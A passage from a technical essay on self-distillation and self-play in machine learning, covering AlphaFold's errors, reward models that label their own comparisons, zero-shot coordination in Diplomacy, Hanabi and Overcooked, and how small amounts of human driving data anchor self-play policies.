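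NeoaPred also gives a reason to be careful with confidence scores after self-distillation, because training on its own most confident predictions could have raised the model's confidence by much more than its accuracy. Only 16% of the initial model's predictions had a confidence above 92. When Jiang and colleagues ran the self-distilled model on 3,000 other combinations, 81% did, which they take as confirmation that the predictions are reliable. The two sets of fragments differ, so the comparison is loose. The 3,000 combinations also have no experimental structures to check the predictions against.

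### How self-labelling can entrench errors

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which is not always the one the protein takes in a cell. Some proteins switch between two distinct shapes. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports that both shapes of every such protein in its dataset appeared in the training data for OpenFold, and so probably in AlphaFold's. The paper attributes AlphaFold's predictions of the switched shapes to memorization of those structures. A network would have trouble correctly labelling a new protein of this kind whose structures it had not memorized, and a single predicted structure could show at most one of the two shapes.

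AlphaFold 3 has a related problem with E3 ubiquitin ligases, a group of proteins that are open when alone and have been seen closed only when bound to another molecule. Abramson and colleagues found that the program predicts the closed shape in both cases. Running the program again with different random seeds does not reproduce the range of shapes a molecule takes in solution. Using these predictions as training labels would add more closed structures to the data and make the next model even less likely to predict an open one.

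AlphaFold also makes errors on proteins that do not fold at all. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025) reports a test on Gbeta1, a small protein in which other researchers had tried mutations at every position. Balasco and colleagues gave AlphaFold versions with up to eight mutations, each of which could completely destabilise the protein in the laboratory. AlphaFold still predicted the normal folded structure. This is probably because a protein that never folds gives a laboratory no structure to deposit in the archive, so the training data contains few examples of proteins that fail to fold.

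Comparing several models can expose some errors. According to NVIDIA's *proteina atomistica data*, the public database of AlphaFold predictions includes structures that leading programs, including AlphaFold 2, do not reproduce from the same sequences. NVIDIA built a replacement dataset by generating new sequences for representative structures and predicting the structures again, so that each sequence and structure were consistent. But programs trained on the PDB can all make the same mistake. Several might predict that the broken versions of Gbeta1 fold, and only an experiment would show that the predictions were wrong.

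### Reward models that label their own comparisons

Researchers have applied the same procedure to preferences. They start with a reward model trained on people's comparisons, have it predict which result people would prefer in pairs that nobody has judged, and keep its confident predictions as new training data.

Jongjin Park and colleagues did this for simulated robots in *SURF* (2022). Their reward model predicts which of two short clips of behaviour a supervisor would prefer. When the model is confident enough about an unlabelled pair, they use its prediction as a label. They also cut the clips at random points to get more training examples from each comparison, much as AlphaFold's developers did with proteins. The robots learned their tasks from fewer labels than the leading earlier method needed. But the supervisor in these experiments was a program that compared clips using the task's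 true reward, so every pair had a correct answer, just as a protein usually has a correct structure. The experiments didn't use human judges, who might have disagreed.

Yifei He and colleagues applied the procedure to language models in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024). They repeated the cycle and reported that the resulting reward models can perform about as well as models trained on the same amount of fully labelled data. When that holds, each comparison the model labels is one fewer for people to label.

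Confidence means something different for a reward model. AlphaFold's score estimates how close a prediction is to a particular structure, while a reward model outputs the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B. That probability can be 60% because the model was trained on too few similar comparisons, in which case more data might move it to 95%. It can also be 60% because the model was trained on plenty and learned correctly that six people in ten prefer A, in which case further training should not change it. A filter that keeps only predictions above 80% discards the pair in both cases.

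The usual data cannot separate these cases, since most comparisons record one person's choice. Separating them requires several people to judge the same pair.

Self-labelling can also distort the comparisons that pass the filter. Suppose 90% of people prefer A in a certain kind of pair, and the reward model has learned this exactly. The prediction passes, and the procedure records it as a plain preference for A. Now suppose the developers use AlphaFold's mixture, with three self-labelled examples for every human one. Among the human labels, 90% favour A. Among the self-made labels, 100% do. A model that fits the mixture will predict

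0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.975

so the one person in ten who prefers B has become one in forty. The protein version of this step does no such harm, because there the minority answers are mostly errors and removing them is the purpose of the exercise. Developers could avoid the distortion by recording the probability, 0.9, in place of the winner. The split would then survive, but the self-made labels would add no information about whether 0.9 was the right figure.

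The choice of labellers matters as well. If they all come from one country, or follow the same written instructions, they may agree on a question on which other people disagree. The reward model will then predict their answer with high confidence, and that confidence will be well calibrated for people like them. Self-labelling would apply their view to thousands of new comparisons. Checking the model against more of their judgements would not reveal the problem, just as checking AlphaFold against more of the PDB would not reveal what it predicts for proteins that never fold.

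Self-labelling is therefore most useful for preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting an answer to address the question. It saves people much less work on disputed matters, because a well-calibrated model will send those comparisons back to them to label.

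## Why self-play alone settles on conventions people do not share

Self-play works well in Go partly because the two players have opposing goals. When players have to cooperate, a program can play almost perfectly with copies of itself and badly with everyone else.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option at random with equal probability wins, draws and loses equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. This strategy misses easy wins against someone who always plays rock. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states the general result that sound self-play methods converge to a *minimax equilibrium* in two-player zero-sum games. If the game is balanced, a player who follows this equilibrium will not lose on average against any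 opponent, a guarantee that goes back to John von Neumann in 1928.

At an equilibrium, by definition, the opponent cannot gain by changing strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the player loses only what the opponent gains, so an opponent who plays strangely may improve the player's average result but cannot make it worse. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one a training run finds.

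The guarantee applies to exact equilibria, which programs for large games only approximate. KataGo's losses to amateurish adversaries show how much room that leaves.

In cooperative games, self-play alone no longer guarantees good results with people, even with infinite computing power and memory, because there may be very many ways to cooperate and people may use only a few of them (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2022). An equilibrium ensures only that neither partner has a reason to change strategy. Partners share a score, so if a person who learned to play elsewhere uses a different strategy and does worse, the agent does worse too. The paper's clearest example is language, since agents that learned to talk to each other from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

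Self-play also explores less in cooperative games than in zero-sum ones. In a zero-sum game, each side keeps looking for weaknesses in the other, which produces new situations to learn from. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a cooperative game, once two copies have found an equilibrium, neither has an incentive to try anything else.

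### Two drivers and ten conventions

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each chooses left or right. Both score +1 if they choose the same side and −1 if they do not. Let p be the probability that a policy chooses right. Two copies of the policy match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and fail to match with probability 2p(1 − p), so their average score is

p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

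The score is lowest, at 0, when p is one half, and rises to 1 as p approaches either 0 or 1. A policy that starts with p at 0.51 will therefore learn to drive on the right, and one that starts at 0.49 will learn to drive on the left. If the starting point is random, each outcome happens half the time, and the policy finishes with a perfect score either way.

When paired with a human who always drives on the right, a policy that keeps right with probability p scores 2p − 1 on average. A policy that learned to keep right therefore scores +1, and one that learned to keep left scores −1. Over many training runs, self-play averages 0 with this person, the same as a driver who chooses a side by tossing a coin.

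Real driving involves many such choices, including who goes first at a junction and what flashing the headlights means. With ten independent choices, each with two equally good answers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 perfect solutions, and people use one of them. Self-play will agree with people on five of the ten choices on average, and on all ten in one run out of 1,024.

All 1,024 solutions earn the same score, so the program's experience would be the same whichever one people had adopted. More play therefore cannot show the program which one to pick. Picking it takes ten bits of information, which a person could supply by answering ten yes-or-no questions.

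Some conventions work better than others, and self-play can discover which. If only 16 of the 1,024 solutions avoided traffic jams, self-play could find those 16, but it could not narrow the choice further, so people would have to supply the remaining four bits of information.

### DORA's results in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a much larger test of this. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit usually needs support from another unit to take a defended region, so players form temporary alliances. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

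In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, with no human data. As in AlphaZero, one network proposes actions and another estimates how well each player will do. A turn often offers more than 10²⁰ possible actions, so DORA considers a small set of candidates for each player and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them. It also tries altered versions of promising actions and adds any that do better to the candidates. Training then moves both networks towards the results of this calculation.

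They first tested the method on France against Austria, a two-player zero-sum version with the same map and rules. Five leading players of this version, including the one ranked first on a popular website, practiced against DORA as much as they wanted, then played 26 games against it. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. It won all 13 games as Austria. Its corrected score as France, which is much harder to play, was 66%.

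Even here, DORA was not close to an exact equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of their games. Its win rate fell to 85.8% when DORA searched for extra candidate actions during play.

In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. If all seven players were equally good, each would score 14.3% on average. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The "human-start agent" began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

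| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORAs, so the first row can't be explained by DORA being the weaker player. The two DORA runs are stronger evidence because they used the same algorithm with different random seeds, and each still scored well below 14.3% among copies of the other.

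Bakhtin and colleagues think this happens because allies must match their orders exactly. Two players who want to attack a third must agree on where to attack, which unit will move and which will support it. Different plans may work equally well, as long as both players follow the same one. A player who supports an attack that the ally never makes wastes a turn, and six opponents who all follow the same plan will not make that mistake with each other.

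Some of DORA's skill carried over. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates human players. The human-like opponents were also programs, so the experiment measures compatibility with imitations of people. The researchers later combined self-play with human data, and the resulting agents did very well in a tournament with people.

More self-play made the human-start agent less compatible with human-like play. In games with six SearchBots, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. These versions used a fixed network, trained on human games, to propose actions throughout self-play. When Bakhtin and colleagues also let self-play update this network, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5%. More self-play had kept making AlphaGo Zero better at Go, but this agent was probably learning to play better with copies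 of itself while getting worse results with others.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards but their own. They must play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which tells a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends early if the players make three mistakes.

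A hint can also have a private meaning. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes one self-play agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". An agent from a separate training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". In the same study, 12 agents trained with SAD, then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi, averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with each other.

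Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a change to self-play that makes such private codes useless during training. In Hanabi, swapping the names of the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play gives each of the two copies its own random relabelling of the colours in every game. If one copy uses "blue" to mean "discard", its partner may see the hint as red or green, so the code fails and training discourages it. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π), the average score of two copies, while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ.

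Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever from the first nine, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its own copy. But a stranger cannot know which of the nine it chose, so their expected score together is 1/9, or about 0.11. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out, and scores 0.9 with any other agent that reasons the same way.

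The table shows the results in Hanabi. The "extra task" trains an agent to predict whether its own cards are playable, which encourages it to use hints for what they literally reveal.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

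The scores with own partners are almost identical, so they give no indication of how an agent will do with strangers.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so playing well with similar programs did not make it a good partner for people.

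Other-Play assumes that someone supplies the symmetries of the game. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried this without success, but training all the levels at once made it competitive. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn the symmetries.

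Knowing the symmetries would still not solve the two-driver problem. Under Other-Play, a policy faces a partner with left and right swapped half the time, so its average score is ½(2p − 1)² − ½(2p − 1)² = 0, whatever p is. The game has no equivalent of the 0.9 lever. If the drivers had a third option, such as crawling past each other down the middle for 0.9 points, Other-Play would choose it, while people would keep driving on the right. Other-Play favors cooperation that needs no convention, so it cannot reveal which convention people have.

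People also rely on the labels that Other-Play ignores. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to a famous landmark, because each expects the other to think of it. They could not pick out that landmark on a map with the names removed.

A convention can be easy to communicate in words. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs and revise them using feedback from self-play alone. These programs gave the best results so far on two cooperation benchmarks. For Hanabi, the researchers also described human players' conventions to the models in ordinary language. The resulting programs outperformed other methods when paired with Will-Hanabi, a bot used to test human-style play. People supplied the information missing from self-play as text, in addition to everything in the models' pretraining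 data.

### Training with many partners

Another approach is to train an agent to recognise a partner's convention and follow it. Researchers often test this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for each soup they deliver. In some kitchens the cooks have to circle a counter, and they block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which introduced this test, found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with a model of human play.

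Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which has two stages:

1. They trained 32 agents separately through self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. They trained a new agent to score as well as possible with all of these partners, which no longer learned.

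Separate training runs settle on different conventions, and earlier versions of the agents stand in for less skilled players. Because these partners do not change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Without the earlier versions, average deliveries with a model of human play fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Adding more partners helped up to about 32, with little improvement beyond that.

In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a variety of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the alternatives, including agents trained by self-play and agents trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the agent trained with human data was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Strouse and colleagues had trained that agent on very little data, half of what they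 recorded from five games in each of five kitchens.

In kitchens with two cooking pots, people used both about equally. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did too, using its more common choice 55.5% of the time, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

For the two drivers, this method would produce a pool in which about half the partners keep left and half keep right. An agent could learn to watch which way the other car is drifting and move to the same side. But it needs time to watch, so it will do no better than self-play if both drivers must choose at the same instant and meet only once. The pool must also cover what people do. Thirty-two partners can include at most 32 of the 1,024 combinations of ten two-option conventions, although an agent might learn to recognise each convention separately. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games may require an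 unrealistically large pool.

### Training in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They trained their agent only with itself, but on kitchen layouts from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. An agent that always practises in the same kitchen can learn a fixed routine, such as walking to the third square from the left. That routine is useless in a new kitchen, so an agent that trains in many kitchens has to learn something more general about making soup with someone else. The hope is that separately trained agents, and people, will arrive at similar general habits.

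Jha and colleagues tested their agent with 80 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. E3T, the strongest rival, had trained in both. Teams with the new agent scored higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play and somewhat lower than teams with E3T. However, people rated the new agent as the least frustrating partner and the best at adapting to them, and it collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that avoiding collisions is a general norm, which the agent learned because getting out of the way helps in almost any kitchen.

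The method assumes that a good general habit exists and that enough variety will reveal it. This is true of collision avoidance but not of driving on the right, because a million different road networks would work equally well with traffic on the left. Even in kitchens, training on many layouts doesn't remove all the arbitrary choices. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that agents trained separately in this way still acted differently in the same situation. The study used these differences to build a varied pool of partners, and the combined method did better than earlier ones in Overcooked, including in tests with people.

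### Traffic rules in the reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, which is about driving. In a simulator called GIGAFLOW, one network controls up to 150 road users at a time as they try to reach their destinations. The network drove 1.6 billion km in training, or about 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of people. It then beat the best existing specialist systems on each of three driving benchmarks. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

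GIGAFLOW's designers supplied many of the conventions themselves, which helps explain the apparent conflict with the example of the two drivers. The reward encourages agents to reach their goals, avoid collisions, stay near the centre of a lane and face along it. It penalises running red lights and stop signs, sharp acceleration and jerky movement. The map determines which side of the road to drive on. Training randomly mirrored the maps, which turned right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy had to learn to infer the correct side from the lanes.

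The designers also varied the weights on these terms between agents. Some agents drove cautiously, others were likely to run traffic lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No agent could see another's weights, so the policy had to cope with a wide range of drivers, much as in Fictitious Co-Play.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show what can happen when the reward omits a rule. They trained a similar but much smaller policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The map marks the lines where a car on a side road must give way, but the reward did not penalize crossing them. The researchers then arranged 63 encounters in which a car on the main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down.

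There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one case. The penalty for collisions had taught the cars to settle who would go first, but not the human rule for deciding. A human driver on the side road would expect to wait, and might be confused to find the other car stopping as well.

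The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently too. It stopped for people waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of tests, and when someone was already crossing, it usually drove behind them instead of stopping. The red-light penalty applied only to the stop line in the car's own lane, so the policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. The policy did much worse than GIGAFLOW on the standard benchmarks, and more training might fix some of these faults. But nothing in the reward favoured the human convention for giving way.

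GIGAFLOW's benchmarks also provide little evidence about cooperation with real drivers, because rule-based programs controlled the other vehicles in all three, although in one the vehicles followed the recorded routes of human drivers. The benchmarks also differ in how they score driving. One penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another car, while another does not penalise it at all. *SPACeR* (2025), another study of self-play driving, credits GIGAFLOW with robust policies but names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. One response has been to add recorded human driving, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a marked improvement from 30 minutes of it.

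### Adapting to partners and knowing what they want

Fictitious Co-Play and cross-environment training need no human data before the agent meets a person, but the agent still needs information from that person. An agent that sees its partner walk clockwise and does the same has learned the convention from the partner's behaviour. The agent learned through self-play how to identify the partner's convention and respond to it, which lets a short observation replace a large collection of recorded games.

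The agent learns in this way which convention its partner follows, but not what the partner wants, because the designers have already fixed that as delivering as many soups as possible. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known and fixed reward, and that their agents do not infer human preferences in general. They expect the agents to be poor partners if the reward is a poor match for how people approach the task.

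*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onions are easy to reach and tomatoes take many extra steps, so agents trained for the highest score make only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, a Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the plan because all its practice partners used onions. The study adds practice partners with varied preferences, including some that lower the score, so that an agent could learn to recognise a partner who wants tomatoes. But the designers have to decide which preferences to include, and they cannot learn from self-play which ones people have.

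The same observed behavior can also have different explanations. Someone who keeps fetching tomatoes may dislike onions, or may not have noticed that the onions are closer. In the first case, they would want the agent to help with tomato soup. In the second, they might prefer that the agent point out the onions.

The kitchen study with 80 people shows that the score can leave out something people care about even when everyone is making the same soup. In a questionnaire by Jha and colleagues, participants rated the agent that kept out of their way higher than E3T, although E3T helped them deliver more soups. A reward for soups delivered would not have steered further self-play towards the partner people liked better.

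## How a small amount of human data steers self-play

A short recording of traffic can show which side of the road people drive on, something self-play cannot reveal. The difficulty is using recordings of people without losing the skill that self-play produces.

A program that only imitates people tends to play worse than they do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Maia, a chess program that learned from millions of human games. The version that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to be weaker than they are, except in games so fast that people rely mostly on intuition.

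### The anchor policy and the choice rule

A compromise is to let a program improve on human play while penalising it for moving too far away. Designers first train a network to predict what people do in recorded games or drives. They then freeze this network, the *anchor policy* τ, and train a second policy π through self-play to maximise

average reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

where D(π ‖ τ) is the KL divergence of the policy from the anchor, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

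Let Q(a) be the reward the policy can expect after action a. For a single decision, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

Adding a little probability to action a changes this total at the rate Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. At the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving probability from a lower-rate action to a higher-rate one would raise the total. Setting the rate to a constant and solving for π(a) gives the choice rule

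π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose action A is worth 1.0 and people pick it 10% of the time, while B is worth 0.8 and people pick it 90% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.1 × exp(10) for A and 0.9 × exp(8) for B. Dividing both by exp(8) leaves about 0.74 and 0.9, so the agent picks A 45% of the time. At λ = 1 it picks A about 12% of the time, close to the human rate, and at λ = 0.01 it picks A almost always.

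If A and B were worth the same, the exponentials would cancel and the agent would copy the human proportions exactly, for any positive λ. The anchor therefore has the most influence when the options earn the same reward, as equally good conventions do.

In self-play, Q also depends on what the other copies do. In the two-driver example, suppose the recordings show people keeping right 99% of the time. Without an anchor, a policy that starts out keeping right 49% of the time learns to keep left. With λ = 0.1, any policy that starts above about 37% learns to keep right, because the penalty outweighs the small early advantage of keeping left. With λ = 0.01, the cut-off is just under 49%, so the penalty changes the outcome only for policies that start close to an even split. A policy that already keeps left reliably continues to do so at either setting.

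The driving studies described below measure the divergence in the opposite direction, D(τ ‖ π). The choice rule is then only approximate, and the exact solution is π(a) = λτ(a)/(c − Q(a)), where c makes the probabilities add up to one. The table compares the two rules for the same A and B.

| λ | Picks A, penalty on D(π ‖ τ) | Picks A, penalty on D(τ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 59% |
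| 0.01 | Almost always | 96% |

The second penalty grows without limit as the policy stops doing something people often do, so the policy still chooses B 4% of the time even when the penalty is given little weight. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses the second penalty for this reason. Jacob and colleagues used the first penalty, which is easier to analyse, and did not find the exact form critical.

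### Planning can make a program more human-like

Jacob and colleagues found that a program can often become stronger without playing less like people. They added an AlphaZero-style tree search to networks trained on human games. Such a search already favours moves the network rates highly, and it approximately maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the network's move probabilities.

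With a well-chosen setting, search raised the accuracy of the strongest Maia network at predicting human chess moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without it. The gains in accuracy make sense if people plan too, because a model that only recognises familiar patterns will miss moves that people find by thinking ahead.

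Jacob and colleagues then adapted the penalty to Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously and ordinary tree search does not apply. At λ = 0.1, their agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than the same search without a penalty. DORA, the agent trained without human data, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

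### Diplodocus among human players

In these experiments, the anchor affected the search during play but not the self-play training. Bakhtin and colleagues added it to training in 2022 to produce Diplodocus. Their human data was not small, since they fitted the anchor to about 46,000 games from an online Diplomacy site, using only the moves of the higher-rated half of players.

Some people follow common practice more closely than others, so Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range. During training, each simulated player drew a λ at random, either 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High and either 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low. In play, both versions modeled the other players with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but chose their own moves with λ = 0.0001 after the first turn.

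At 0.0001, the anchor hardly restrains the agent's own choices. The human data probably affects play more through the agent's forecasts of the other six players and through its value network, which learned from games where players acted somewhat like people. This is a sensible way to play with people who make mistakes, because the agent can expect their mistakes without copying them.

The researchers tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each agent played 50 games, each against six humans. All players were anonymous, and the humans knew that one of the seven was a program but not which. An average player would score 14.3%. The rankings cover the 43 participants who played at least five games and use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the country played.

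| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout self-play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout self-play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games. But Diplodocus-High's lead of 14 points over DORA is nearly three standard errors, and this lead is consistent with the results of games between programs.

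Three expert players also reviewed each agent's games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another called it very weak. The expert who praised Diplodocus-Low described Diplodocus-High as "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". The same expert thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, and it did not appear to allow for players who wanted revenge.

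### Why a human starting point is not enough

It is simpler to start self-play from a network trained on human games and apply no penalty afterwards, but the Diplomacy agent trained this way got worse with human-like partners as it practised. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained a version of it, called DNVI, to compare with Diplodocus. In games against a varied population of programs, DNVI had an average score of 15%, DORA 13%, and the two versions of Diplodocus 28% to 29%. All four used the same network design. As training went on, DNVI predicted human moves less accurately, while Diplodocus-High's predictions stayed accurate as its score rose.

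A starting point affects only where training begins, because the updates after that depend on reward alone. Two things can then move the policy away from human play. The first is chance. If two openings are equally good and people choose them 70% and 30% of the time, random variation in training may shift the proportions to 60% and 40%, and the reward won't shift them back. With a penalty for departing from human play, the best policy still uses the openings 70% and 30% of the time.

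Second, copies of the same program make different partners from people. A joint attack in Diplomacy may not be worth trying with people who issue the matching order only half the time, but copies can learn to issue it nearly every time, so self-play will favour the attack. Each such change also affects which strategies work best for the other copies, which can lead to further changes.

The human-trained anchor has to stay fixed. If designers replaced it with the latest policy after every round, each round would stay close to the one before, but the policy could still drift far from human play over many rounds. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies the method to Hanabi, keeps the same anchor throughout for this reason.

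### Thirty minutes of human driving

Diplodocus shows that an anchor can help, but not how much human data it needs. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, fitted an anchor to 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of driving. They tested their cars in 10,000 new scenes where all other vehicles followed recorded human paths. The anchor reduced collisions from 27.3% of tests to 14.65%. That rate was still far too high, and the cars had practised in only 200 scenes.

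*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Vinitsky and five others, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much faster simulator. The policy started from random behaviour and trained for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of driving. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and λ was 0.075.

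The main test again used 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic. A recorded car cannot brake for the tested car and may hit it from behind, so Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as the tested car's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the tested car was moving towards it. They compared their policy with SMART, a leading model that learns to drive by imitation.

| Training | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
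|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human driving | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation, 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained to imitate 52 days of human driving. Adding more human data made no clear difference to at-fault collisions, although total collisions continued to fall.

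The table also contains less favourable results. With a ten-minute anchor, at-fault collisions fell but total collisions rose, so there may be a minimum below which the anchor contains too little human data to help. Cars with a 30-minute anchor left the road more than twice as often as those with none. The human data made the cars safer around others but did not increase the share of trips without a mishap, since collisions and road departures together came to 3.3% without human data and 3.4% with 30 minutes of it.

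Much of the improvement around others seems to come from slowing down. The anchored cars took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the unanchored cars. The researchers also saw the anchored cars keep a greater distance, cut in less and give way at junctions.

The hurry was a side effect of training, which discounts each reward by 1% per step, so arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. People want to arrive on time but seldom as soon as physically possible. The designers left that preference out of the reward, and the anchor partly made up for it.

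The remaining crashes were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the tested car's velocity, a common indicator of injury risk. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when this change exceeds 15 mph, which happened in 23.3% of these collisions without an anchor and 2.0% with one. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The reported averages are much closer, at 2.10 and 1.78 metres per second. But the first average is too low to be consistent with the study's own breakdown by speed, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

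A separate score measures how closely the distribution of speeds, distances and road positions matches human driving. It rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stopped improving. SMART scored 0.755 despite crashing more, so a model can resemble human drivers more closely on average and still drive less safely among them.

The realism score was no higher with the 30-hour anchor than with the 30-minute one, even though the 30-hour anchor drove much better by itself among recorded traffic, completing 67% of scenes without mishap compared with 37%. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the quality of the anchor limits the score, but the reward for arriving early may also limit it, since that reward stayed the same however much human data the anchor had.

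### What the thirty minutes leaves out

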